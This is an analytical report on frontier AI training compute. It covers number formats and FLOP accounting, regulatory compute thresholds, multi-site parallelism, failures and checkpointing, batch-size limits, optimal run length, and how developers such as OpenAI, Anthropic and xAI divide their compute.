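For a given model and dataset, the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives the same FLOP count in every format, though the developer finishes sooner in a lower-precision format. An outsider who estimates compute from hardware, however, needs to know which format the developer used. A cluster of 100,000 B200s running for 100 days at 30% utilisation performs 6.5×10^26 FLOP if the analyst uses the BF16 peak, and 1.3×10^27 with the FP8 peak. If the developer trained in BF16, the higher figure is twice the true count. If it trained in FP8 and achieved the same utilisation, the higher figure is right, and the model processed twice as much data or used more parameters than it could have in BF16.

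Epoch AI has published figures at both 16-bit and 8-bit speeds. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses 16-bit speed, to match GPT-4's training, and finds that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. At 8-bit speed, it could do about 46. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 3.7 million Blackwell chips that could perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training took. That works out to about 5×10^15 FLOP/s per chip, which is Blackwell's 8-bit speed. In BF16, the same chips would perform about fifty times as much computation as Grok 4's training took.

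Analysts with a correct count of operations can still disagree about how much weight to give an FP4 operation. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a good test because Nvidia published its size, amount of training data and number formats. The table gives three counts of its pretraining compute, all calculated from those figures.

| Convention | Weight of one FP4 operation | Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining (FLOP) |
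|---|---|---|
| Raw operations | 1 | 6.6×10^24 |
| Adjusted for lost quality | about 0.7 to 0.9 | 4.8 to 5.8×10^24 |
| 16-bit equivalents | 0.25 | at least 2.4×10^24 |

The raw count is 6 × 55 billion parameters × 20 trillion tokens.

The quality-adjusted count is the compute with which a BF16 run of the same model would have reached the same loss. In Nvidia's 2025 study, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP4 had a loss about one percentage point worse than in NVFP4 and needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss. At that rate, Ultra's gap of 0.4% corresponds to about 13% more tokens, which gives 5.8×10^24 FLOP. But a larger model that has already seen far more data needs more extra tokens for the same improvement. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, gives a lower estimate of 4.8×10^24 FLOP. If Nvidia's short BF16 continuations understate the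 gap, the true figure is lower still.

For 16-bit equivalents, Kumar and colleagues' cost formula multiplies each operation by its number of bits and divides by 16:

C = (6 ÷ 16) × N × D × P

An FP4 operation then counts as a quarter of a BF16 one. If 15% of Ultra's operations were in BF16 and the rest in FP4, the weighted total is 2.4×10^24. Ultra kept some other layers in longer formats, so the real figure is somewhat higher. A weight based on chip speed would depend on the chip, because an FP4 operation takes a quarter as long as a BF16 operation on a B200 and a sixth as long on a B300.

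The raw count is a much better guide to what a model has learned than the 16-bit equivalent. The quality-adjusted estimate for Ultra is 12% to 28% below the raw count but roughly twice the 16-bit equivalent. The quality loss is even smaller in FP8. The 16-bit equivalent is more useful for estimating how much hardware a run occupied.

### Why a change of format is a one-time gain

A developer that moves from BF16 to FP8 gets up to twice as many operations from the same chips, but only once. Moving to FP4 offers one more gain. Going below FP4 offers little, because a 2-bit format has only four possible values and accuracy losses rise steeply below 4 bits.

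Moving to FP4 also yields a smaller speedup than the increase in peak speed, because the layers that stay in BF16 take up a growing share of the time. With 85% of the arithmetic in FP4 and 15% in BF16, a B200 finishes 2.8 times as fast as it would entirely in BF16. With 95% in FP8, roughly the share in Nvidia's FP8 baseline, and the rest in BF16, it finishes 1.9 times as fast. Moving from FP8 to FP4 makes the calculation about 1.5 times as fast on a B200 and 1.8 times as fast on a B300. Time spent on memory and networking would reduce the gain further.

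On Rubin, the BF16 layers would take longer than all the FP4 layers together, so developers will have a strong reason to move the BF16 layers to FP8, which Nvidia suggested as an alternative in a 2025 study.

A one-time gain can look like lasting growth if it falls within the period used to measure a trend. If a change of number format doubles compute over three years, it multiplies annual growth by 1.26. Raw compute that grew 5x a year over that period would have grown only 4x a year without the new format, and could grow no faster than that afterwards if nothing else changed. If developers moved from BF16 to FP4 and got the full fourfold speedup over the same three years, the underlying rate would be 3.1x a year.

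Some of the growth in training compute from GPT-4 to Grok 4 may come from a switch to FP8. Compute grew 3.9x a year in raw FLOP, or 2.9x a year in 16-bit equivalents if xAI trained Grok 4 in FP8. The extra operations would still have contributed almost fully to what Grok 4 learned, but the next model could not get the same boost from FP8.

### The legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both count operations without adjusting for precision, so an FP4 operation counts as much as a BF16 one. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring stricter duties for its provider, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its definition of a floating-point operation covers any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers, whatever their length. California's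 law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid it by switching to an integer format.

A developer therefore cannot get below a threshold by training the same model on the same data in a shorter format. Shorter formats do make the thresholds cheaper to cross, because the same chips reach 10^26 operations in about half the time in FP8. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining stayed below the European threshold under all three conventions, but both laws also count later training, such as RL.

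An outside check is harder, because a regulator estimating compute from the number of chips and the length of the run also has to know the number format. A BF16 run of 8×10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold, but an analyst who assumed FP8 speed would estimate it at 1.6×10^26, which is above it.

American chip export controls use a different convention, rating a chip by its operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 gets almost the same rating in BF16 and FP8, while a B300's rating is 50% higher in FP4 than in FP8. This convention suits a rule about hardware but would measure training poorly, because it would count Nemotron 3 Ultra's run as only about half the compute the model appears to have benefited from.

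## Running one training job across a whole site or several sites

To use all the chips at a site in one run, a developer needs a network that joins every building, software that divides the work among hundreds of thousands of chips, and a way to keep training when some of them fail.

Meta's Prometheus is the best-documented attempt. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings function as a single machine. It also says that Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase of the site. But chips on one network can be split among several runs, so far fewer may have worked on Muse at any one time. Prometheus also has two generations of Nvidia hardware, with Rubin chips to follow. If chips of different speeds get equal shares of a run, the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones.

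### How engineers divide a run

Training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and the running averages that the software uses to set the size of each parameter update. A model with 2 trillion parameters therefore needs about 32 TB, the memory of more than a hundred B300s, before counting intermediate results. Engineers combine several ways of splitting the work.

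| Method | What engineers split | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices inside each layer | Partial results, in every layer |
| Expert parallelism | The "experts", alternative parts of a layer of which each token uses only a few | Tokens, which travel to their experts and back |
| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of layers, into consecutive slices | The output of one slice, which is the input of the next |
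| Data parallelism | The batch, with a full copy of the model for each portion | Gradients, once per step |

*RAPID-LLM* (2025) reports how Meta divided the last stage of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, its 2024 model, across 16,384 H100s. The chips held 8 copies of the model. Meta divided each copy into 16 slices of layers and spread the matrices in each slice over 8 chips. Texts at this stage were up to 131,000 tokens long, so Meta also split each text into 16 parts. Multiplying 8 × 16 × 8 × 16 gives the 16,384 chips.

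The best way to divide a training job depends on the speed of the links between chips. A B200 can exchange 1,800 GB per second with other chips in its rack, or 900 GB per second each way, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Between racks, Prometheus provides 800 gigabits per second per chip, or 100 GB per second each way, a ninth as much. Delays also grow with distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a Meta network for more than 100,000 chips, compared with delays within a rack, delays were 7 times longer between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times longer between zones and 30 times longer between buildings. The links between zones and between buildings could carry only about 36% of the traffic that the chips could send at full speed.

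Engineers keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links because the next calculation cannot start until the partial results arrive. Traffic from expert and pipeline parallelism partly overlaps with computation. Data parallelism moves large volumes of data, but most of the exchange can happen while the chips are still calculating other gradients, so copies of the model can be in different buildings. Even a 512-chip job can run two to three times slower if servers are assigned at random, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

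### Utilisation in large runs

Engineers usually measure utilisation as model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

Training takes the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, plus an amount for attention that grows with the length of the text. Model FLOP utilization includes only the arithmetic that the model requires, so calculations that the chips repeat after a failure do not raise it. Values in Epoch AI's database range from 17% to 55%.

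| Run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 25,000 A100s | about 34% (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | about 38% |
| Apertus 70B | 4,096 GH200s | about 31% (calculated) |
| Meta's 2026 reliability test | 98,304 H100s | 45% or 23%, depending on number format (calculated) |
| Beam | B300s | 21% in steady running, 18% with restarts |

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that each chip processed 723 tokens per second in training Apertus, an open Swiss model. The table compares this speed with the chip's 16-bit peak. Reaching it took a lot of work on the network and the communication software, and each chip still did only about 80% as much as in a small cluster.

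*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Meta test. The test's 4.5×10^14 FLOP/s per chip is 45% of an H100's peak in BF16 or 23% of its peak in FP8, but the paper does not say which format the test used.

The table's newest values are for Beam, which Reflection AI released in November 2026 and describes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token, so its chips do relatively little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. Faster chips make this imbalance worse. A B200 does 16-bit arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but its links within the rack are only twice as fast.

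Analysts often assume 30% utilization when they estimate how much training compute a site could deliver. That is reasonable for 16-bit training but may be too high for a sparse model like Beam. At Beam's 18%, a site would deliver 40% less training compute than at 30%.

### Failures, restarts and checkpoints

In ordinary pretraining, no chip can start the next step until the gradients from all the others have arrived. One failed chip therefore stops the whole run, and one slow connection delays it. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur et al., 2026) reports that the slowest data transfers largely determine the performance of very large pretraining jobs.

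Salpekar and colleagues classified the interruptions of a Meta job on about 32,000 chips. Hardware caused 78% of them. Faulty chip memory accounted for 23%, and network switches and cables for 5%. The hardest cases to diagnose were silent errors, in which a chip kept running but returned wrong numbers. In one case, 32 of a model's 2 trillion parameters jumped to enormous values. Engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

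The newest failure rate comes from Prometheus. While Meta trained Muse Wonder, one of its latest models, an interruption occurred about once every 47,000 chip-hours. Firmware fixes have since raised this to more than 54,000. On 400,000 chips, roughly the number at Abilene, the newer rate means an interruption every

54,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.135 hours, or 8.1 minutes.

Meta had a failure every 18 minutes in its work with 100,000 H100s, or one per 30,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 400,000 chips would stop every four and a half minutes.

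To avoid starting again from the beginning, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the running averages. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 24 TB. Suppose that saving it halts the run for 5 seconds, which would require storage that can absorb almost 5 TB per second. Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, while infrequent ones mean that each failure destroys more work, on average half the interval between two checkpoints. With a failure every 8.1 minutes, the approximate costs are:

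| Time between checkpoints | Time spent saving | Work lost to failures | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 25% | 2% | 27% |
| 70 seconds | 7% | 7% | 14% |
| 5 minutes | 2% | 31% | 33% |

The best interval between saves is approximately the square root of (2 × saving time × time between failures), which here is 70 seconds. Modern systems reduce the training time lost to saving by copying the data to ordinary server memory first and writing it to storage while training continues.

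Restarting can take far more time than saving a checkpoint. With about 100,000 chips, Meta needed up to 10 minutes to replace the failed hardware, reconnect all the chips and reload the model. Reconnecting took 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 chips. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart left only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time, before counting lost work. On 400,000 chips, a 10-minute restart would be longer than the average time between failures, and the run would make almost no progress.

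Salpekar and colleagues found a way around this by using the copies of the model that data parallelism already provides. Their test had 12 copies, each on 8,192 chips, in four buildings. When one copy failed, the other 11 continued, and the repaired copy later fetched the current parameters directly from a healthy one. The whole run stood still for only 3 of the 10 minutes and worked at eleven-twelfths of its speed for the other 7. Time spent on effective training rose to

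(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%.

The only full-scale evidence for this method is one short run in which the researchers deliberately shut down a copy. To check whether missing copies harm the finished model, they trained much smaller models on 256 chips and found no lasting difference.

Part of the 3-minute stall came from the power system. Chips draw much more power while they calculate than while they wait for data, and in a synchronised run they all switch between the two at nearly the same time. Epoch AI notes that a large cluster's demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts. When the test run stopped, equipment that prevents abrupt changes in power added 45 seconds to the delay. A software bug added another 45. Meta had found solutions to both and expected the stall to fall to about a minute and a half, but had not repeated the full-scale test.

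Lee and colleagues report that Muse Wonder's goodput, the share of time in which a run makes progress, was more than 85% in pretraining and 90% in RL. To keep 85% on 400,000 chips with a failure every 8.1 minutes, the whole run could lose no more than 73 seconds per interruption on average. Meta's expected stall of a minute and a half would be slightly too long.

Engineers can also prevent some failures from interrupting the run. OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip companies developed a network protocol called MRC, which sends each transfer over hundreds of paths at once and avoids a broken path within microseconds. The Decoder's *OpenAI built a networking protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, and NVIDIA* reports that MRC is in use at Abilene and the Fairwater sites, and that while training a recent frontier model, OpenAI rebooted four network switches without having to coordinate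 with the teams running the jobs. The design can connect more than 100,000 chips through only two layers of switches, but that does not establish that all of the roughly 400,000 chips at Abilene could join one run.

### The limit on batch size

With more chips, a developer can process more tokens in each step and finish in fewer steps. This works only up to a point. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of how best to change the parameters, and a larger batch makes the estimate more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, further tokens add little. OpenAI researchers described the trade-off in 2018 with two formulas:

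steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit ÷ B)

tokens = D_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit)

B is the number of tokens per step, and B_crit is the critical batch size. S_min and D_min are the fewest steps and the fewest tokens in which the model could reach a given loss. At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum of each. If the developer then doubles both the chips and the batch, the run takes 25% fewer steps and finishes 25% sooner, but it uses 50% more tokens and compute. At ten times the critical size, increasing the batch further could shorten the run by at most 9%.

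The alternative is to keep the batch the same and give each chip fewer tokens, so that every step takes less time. But a step cannot be shorter than the time data takes to pass through all the layers and back. Pipeline parallelism also becomes less efficient, because the later slices of the model are idle until the first data reach them. In a simple schedule with p slices and a batch that arrives in m portions, the chips are idle for (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1) of the time. With 16 slices, that is 19% for 64 portions and 48% for 16 portions.

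Larger datasets allow larger batches. In a 2025 study by Bergsma and colleagues, the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Epoch AI extrapolates from this study to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens per step for a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens, which is well above any batch size that developers have published. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. The square-root rule gives about 250 million tokens per step for a dataset of 100 trillion, or only about 600 tokens per chip when spread over 400,000 chips.

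Very large runs are still possible under the limit, but they put more load on the network. If a developer puts ten times as much compute into a run and splits the increase equally between model size and training data, both grow 3.2-fold. The critical batch size grows only 1.8-fold, so the run needs 1.8 times as many steps. To finish in the same time, the chips have to complete each step in about 56% of the time while exchanging gradients for a model 3.2 times larger. The limit most restricts a developer that wants to use a gigawatt site to finish a moderately sized run in a few days.

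### Pretraining across several campuses

Since data parallelism tolerates long delays, the copies of a model can be on different campuses. As an extreme case, Epoch AI considered a hypothetical 10 GW network of 3.7 million Blackwell chips that could perform 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilisation. It placed the chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States, near gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connected the sites with a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

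The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them per token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 1.1 billion tokens per step, it needs about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows the sites a quarter of a second per step to combine their gradients, so that training takes at most 5% longer than on a single campus. The gradients are 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or about 1.15 million gigabits. A connection of 6 million gigabits per second transfers them in 190 milliseconds, and the distance between the sites adds another 24 milliseconds.

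Each link in the ring would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only $410 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of the data centers, even excluding their chips. On these figures, neither distance nor the price of fibre rules out the design.

Reliability is a bigger problem. Epoch AI assumes that engineers have solved coordination within each site. At Prometheus's current failure rate, a run on 3.7 million chips would be interrupted every 53 seconds, or once every 11 steps, so it would need a recovery method that rarely stopped the other chips. Epoch AI also mentions the extra points of failure, the permits needed in many states, and the risk that a future training method might require more communication than the links could carry. It expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can and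 to spread runs over many sites mainly when they need more than 10 GW.

Developers have published much less ambitious examples. Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 in more than one data center. Epoch AI suspects that the chips were in two to four neighbouring buildings, so they may not have been on separate campuses. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart. The test shows that the method works over long distances, but doesn't show that it works at the scale of a frontier run.

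Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google's new Virgo network is supposed to turn a whole campus into one system, and that networks between regions are only beginning to appear. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, claims to have the first commercial cluster of this kind, with two H200 sites 52 miles apart joined at 111,200 gigabits per second. Its published comparison used only one rack at each site, far too few to test what happens when tens of thousands of chips send gradients at once.

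Microsoft wants its planned links between Atlanta and its other data centers to support training across distant regions. Its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin are about 1,100 km apart, and a signal takes roughly 6 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre. To exchange the gradients of a 5-trillion-parameter model in a quarter of a second, Microsoft would need 320,000 gigabits per second between the two sites, or about seven pairs of fibres with the equipment in Epoch AI's design. It could use less bandwidth by sending gradients while the chips are still calculating. The plan is therefore technically plausible, but there appears to be no public record of such a run. Meta's target of about a million chips working in lockstep at Prometheus is also still a plan.

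### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

RL needs much less communication between sites because much of the computation goes into generating attempts, which each site can do on its own tasks with its own copy of the model. Each site sends back the text of its attempts and their scores, and occasionally receives updated parameters. The chips that calculate those updates still have to exchange gradients at every step, but they can all be on one campus.

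For Beam, Reflection AI generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on 10,500 GB300s, or about 41 per second. Even if each attempt were 100,000 tokens long, the text would come to less than 20 MB per second, which an ordinary business internet connection could carry. Sending the model's parameters takes more bandwidth. For the model in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, sending a new 8-bit copy to another site every ten minutes would take about 1,000 gigabits per second, one six-thousandth of what pretraining would need.

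Reflection AI trained Beam with asynchronous RL, in which generation and learning do not have to wait for each other. Some attempts therefore come from slightly outdated versions of the model, which can make learning less stable, but the company reports that Beam's scores were still improving when it ended the run. However, Beam's RL used far fewer chips than a gigawatt site has, and developers of the largest closed models have published little about how they distribute their RL.

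## How long a run lasts and how much of a company's compute it gets

A network that joins every chip at a site sets only an upper limit on the size of a run. The developer still has to decide how long to train and how many chips to take away from other work:

training compute = company's total peak speed × share given to the run × utilisation × duration

These factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. If a company quadruples its chips and doubles the length of its runs but halves the share each run gets, its largest run uses four times as much compute.

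### How long frontier runs last

Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x), doubling about every two years. The estimate covers 38 models that were among the five largest at release and whose training time Epoch could estimate.

Extending the fitted line to the end of 2026 gives runs of roughly seven months. There appears to be no public figure for a recent closed model to check this against. GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024.

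### Why a run can be too long

Chips and training methods keep improving, so a company that starts a very long run commits to hardware and methods that a company starting later can improve on. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) expressed this as a formula. Epoch AI, which has since updated the formula's inputs, now estimates that computing per dollar grows 1.35x a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Each year of waiting therefore makes a month of training on the same budget 1.35 × 3 = 4.05 times as productive.

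Suppose two companies have equal budgets and both want a finished model in 18 months. One buys its chips and starts training at once. The other waits nine months, by which time each month of training is 4.05^0.75 = 2.9 times as productive. The second company trains for half as long but still gets 43% more out of its run.

Waiting too long is also a mistake, because too little time remains. The best length is

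1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

At that length, waiting another month would make the remaining months about 12% more productive but use up about 12% of the training time. The table applies the same growth rates to runs of other lengths with the same budget and deadline.

| Length of run | Productivity of each month (1 = starting at the deadline) | Result compared with the best length |
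|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.70 | 67% |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 0.37 | 100% |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 94% |
| 18 months | 0.12 | 70% |
| 24 months | 0.06 | 46% |

A run of six months to a year comes within about 6% of the best result, so a company loses little by running slightly past nine months. The best length is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms improve. The formula gives 12 months if better algorithms halve compute needs each year, and less than six months if they cut them sixfold.

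The 2022 version put the limit at 14 to 15 months. It used a slower rate of algorithmic progress, about 1.7x a year, taken from image recognition, and it included growing budgets, which give a company another reason to wait. Epoch AI leaves budgets out of its current estimate because developers can add newly bought chips during a run. But in May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a formula for a cluster that grows during training while the algorithms stay fixed. With current growth rates and budgets rising 3.5x a year, it gives a limit of about six and a half months, because much of the compute arrives late, when the run's methods are already out of date.

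Developers do not seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship program between Epoch researchers and Harvard students, examined 95 training runs. On average, the chips used had been on the market for two and a half years and offered about half the performance per dollar of the best available. New chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often brings no better hardware. Chips also keep their value after a run ends, whereas the formula assigns their whole cost to one model. Researchers from the open-source group EleutherAI said they found progress too hard to predict to plan around.

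The predicted limit on run length has held up better than the theory behind it. The longest run in the data took six months, which ruled out only the strictest version of the limit. In a reply, an Epoch researcher agreed that developers mainly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold. Competition gives companies a reason to stop well before a year, and the table shows that they lose little quality by stopping at six months.

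### Growth after runs stop getting longer

Epoch AI expects training time to reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from 5x to 3.6x, or from 4x to 2.9x, depending on the starting rate. After three years, the largest run would use 2.7 times less compute than on the old trend.

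The slowdown could be greater. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but a 1.4x annual increase in run length accounts for only a fifth to a quarter of compute growth of 4x to 5x a year. If longer runs did contribute a third, growth without that contribution would be 2.5x to 2.9x a year.

Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading runs across more of them. A company whose runs are still short could also lengthen them. Going from 100 days to 8.6 months multiplies a run's compute by 2.6, though this gain can't be repeated.

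### What else the chips are for

Chips used in a long training run are unavailable for other work. Companies also need chips to serve customers, test ideas in small experiments, generate synthetic data (training text written by existing models), and train models they never release. According to Epoch AI, Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025 used 32,000 H100s, though Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 for its frontier models. The run was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released.

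OpenAI's 2024 spending is the clearest evidence of how a leading developer divides its compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $7 billion on compute, with about $2 billion going to serving customers and $5 billion to research and development. The figures come from investor documents from September 2024, so the final quarter is a projection. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research cost was spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion.

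Final training runs of released models cost only about $500 million. Most of that probably went to GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI believes trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million.

If GPT-4.5 was trained in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, the middle values of the same ranges give a training compute of about 2×10^26 FLOP, three times the doubtful figure in Epoch AI's model database. Even the smallest cluster and shortest duration give 9×10^25 FLOP. GPT-4.5 was probably closer to the 4x line than the database figure is, though still below it.

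A training run that accounts for a small share of a company's annual spending can still use a large share of its chips for a few months. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and nearly 400,000 a year later, so it probably had around 200,000 in mid-2024. If so, training GPT-4.5 would have used between a fifth and a half of them.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses figures the two companies published when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. A company that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments, which would explain MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's. MiniMax's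 figure also depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost is uncertain by a factor of ten. Measured in FLOP rather than spending, the share of final runs is probably higher at all three companies, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives newer but less detailed figures. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66%, or $5.93 billion, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The latter share was at least 52% a year earlier. Anthropic manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how much of its compute goes to final runs.

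The size of the final run depends heavily on that undisclosed share. If Anthropic had spent a tenth of the $5.93 billion on one final run, at $2 per H100e-hour, it would have bought about 6×10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. That is slightly more than Grok 4 used and about a third of the 4x line's value for mid-2026. Half the money would have bought about 3×10^27 FLOP, well above the line.

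Some forecasters expect final training runs to remain a minor use of a company's compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and no more than about 20% for training runs.

### How much compute each company has

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total capacity over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI converted the last figure to about 1.7 million H100e and estimated that Anthropic had more than 1 million and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and its documentation, published in September, give fuller estimates, which include chips that the companies rent and cover both research and serving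 customers.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 4.0x |
| xAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 3.0x |
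| Total | 1.47 million | 6.13 million | 4.2x |

The growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from the company's reported cloud spending. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, but the spending method gives about 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024, which would reduce OpenAI's growth in 2025 from 4.5x to 3.2x. The total for Meta's lab, like Google DeepMind's, depends on a guess about its share of the parent company's hardware, because Meta also uses AI chips to choose the posts and ads its users see.

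Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects the company's capacity to more than triple, because newer chips cost less for their speed. Anthropic's compute costs in the second quarter were four times those of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that they reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. Capacity probably grew more slowly than spending, because Anthropic pays high prices for some of the chips it rents from SpaceX.

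xAI may have gained little. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that SpaceX had about 1.1 million H100e left for it after renting out Colossus 1. Google's lease has since taken roughly 280,000 of those. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are also due to rise to about $3.1 billion a month in December, according to Tom's Hardware. At the price Google pays, that would rent about 940,000 H100e in total. Subtracting all the leases from the current size of Colossus 1 and 2 leaves xAI about half a million H100e, fewer than it had at the end of 2025. This is a rough guess, because Anthropic may pay a different price and SpaceX is opening new buildings. SpaceX could also take chips back for a large Grok run, since either side can end the Anthropic lease on 90 days' notice after initial periods that expire in January and March 2027.

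### How reinforcement learning blurs the largest run

A pretraining run has a clear beginning and end, but RL can continue for months on the same pretrained model, called the base model, while the company releases improved versions. Epoch AI assumed that five of OpenAI's reasoning models, from o1-preview to an early version of o3, were built on GPT-4o or its smaller version. It estimated that RL and other later training added between 1% and 30% to the compute OpenAI had already used to train those base models.

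As RL grows, the size of the largest run depends increasingly on how analysts count. Imagine a company that spends three months and 10^27 FLOP on pretraining and then applies RL for eight months:

| Release | Months since pretraining began | New RL compute (FLOP) | All compute behind the model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2×10^26 | 1.2×10^27 |
| B | 8 | 4×10^26 | 1.6×10^27 |
| C | 11 | 8×10^26 | 2.4×10^27 |

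A chart of training compute by release would show a doubling in six months, even though the company never ran a larger job than the original pretraining. If it had instead restarted RL from the base model for each release, the earlier RL would not count towards model C's training compute and would look like research spending.

The nine-month argument also applies less directly to RL, because it depends on a developer fixing its methods at the start and having nothing to sell until the end. During RL, a developer can change the tasks, the training method and the number of chips between releases, and each release brings in money. But a new base model pretrained with better methods will eventually be worth more than further RL on the old one.

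The same chips also perform fewer FLOP in RL than in pretraining, because generating text keeps their arithmetic units less busy. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining but 5–20% for RL, and only 1–10% in their appendix. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2×10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 25% utilisation and less than half of that at 10%. A company that moves chips from pretraining to RL can therefore report less training compute even if it uses the same number of chips.

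### When total compute and the largest run diverge

OpenAI's total compute grew three- to fivefold in 2025, but GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Over the same period, the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion to $8 billion, and it used the money for things other than one larger final training run.

xAI did the reverse. At the end of 2024 it had one of the two smallest fleets among the five developers, about half the size of OpenAI's, but two months later it released Grok-3, then the largest known model. At 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 equals the output of xAI's entire fleet for about three months. OpenAI could have trained a larger model at the time if it had been willing to give up most of its other work.

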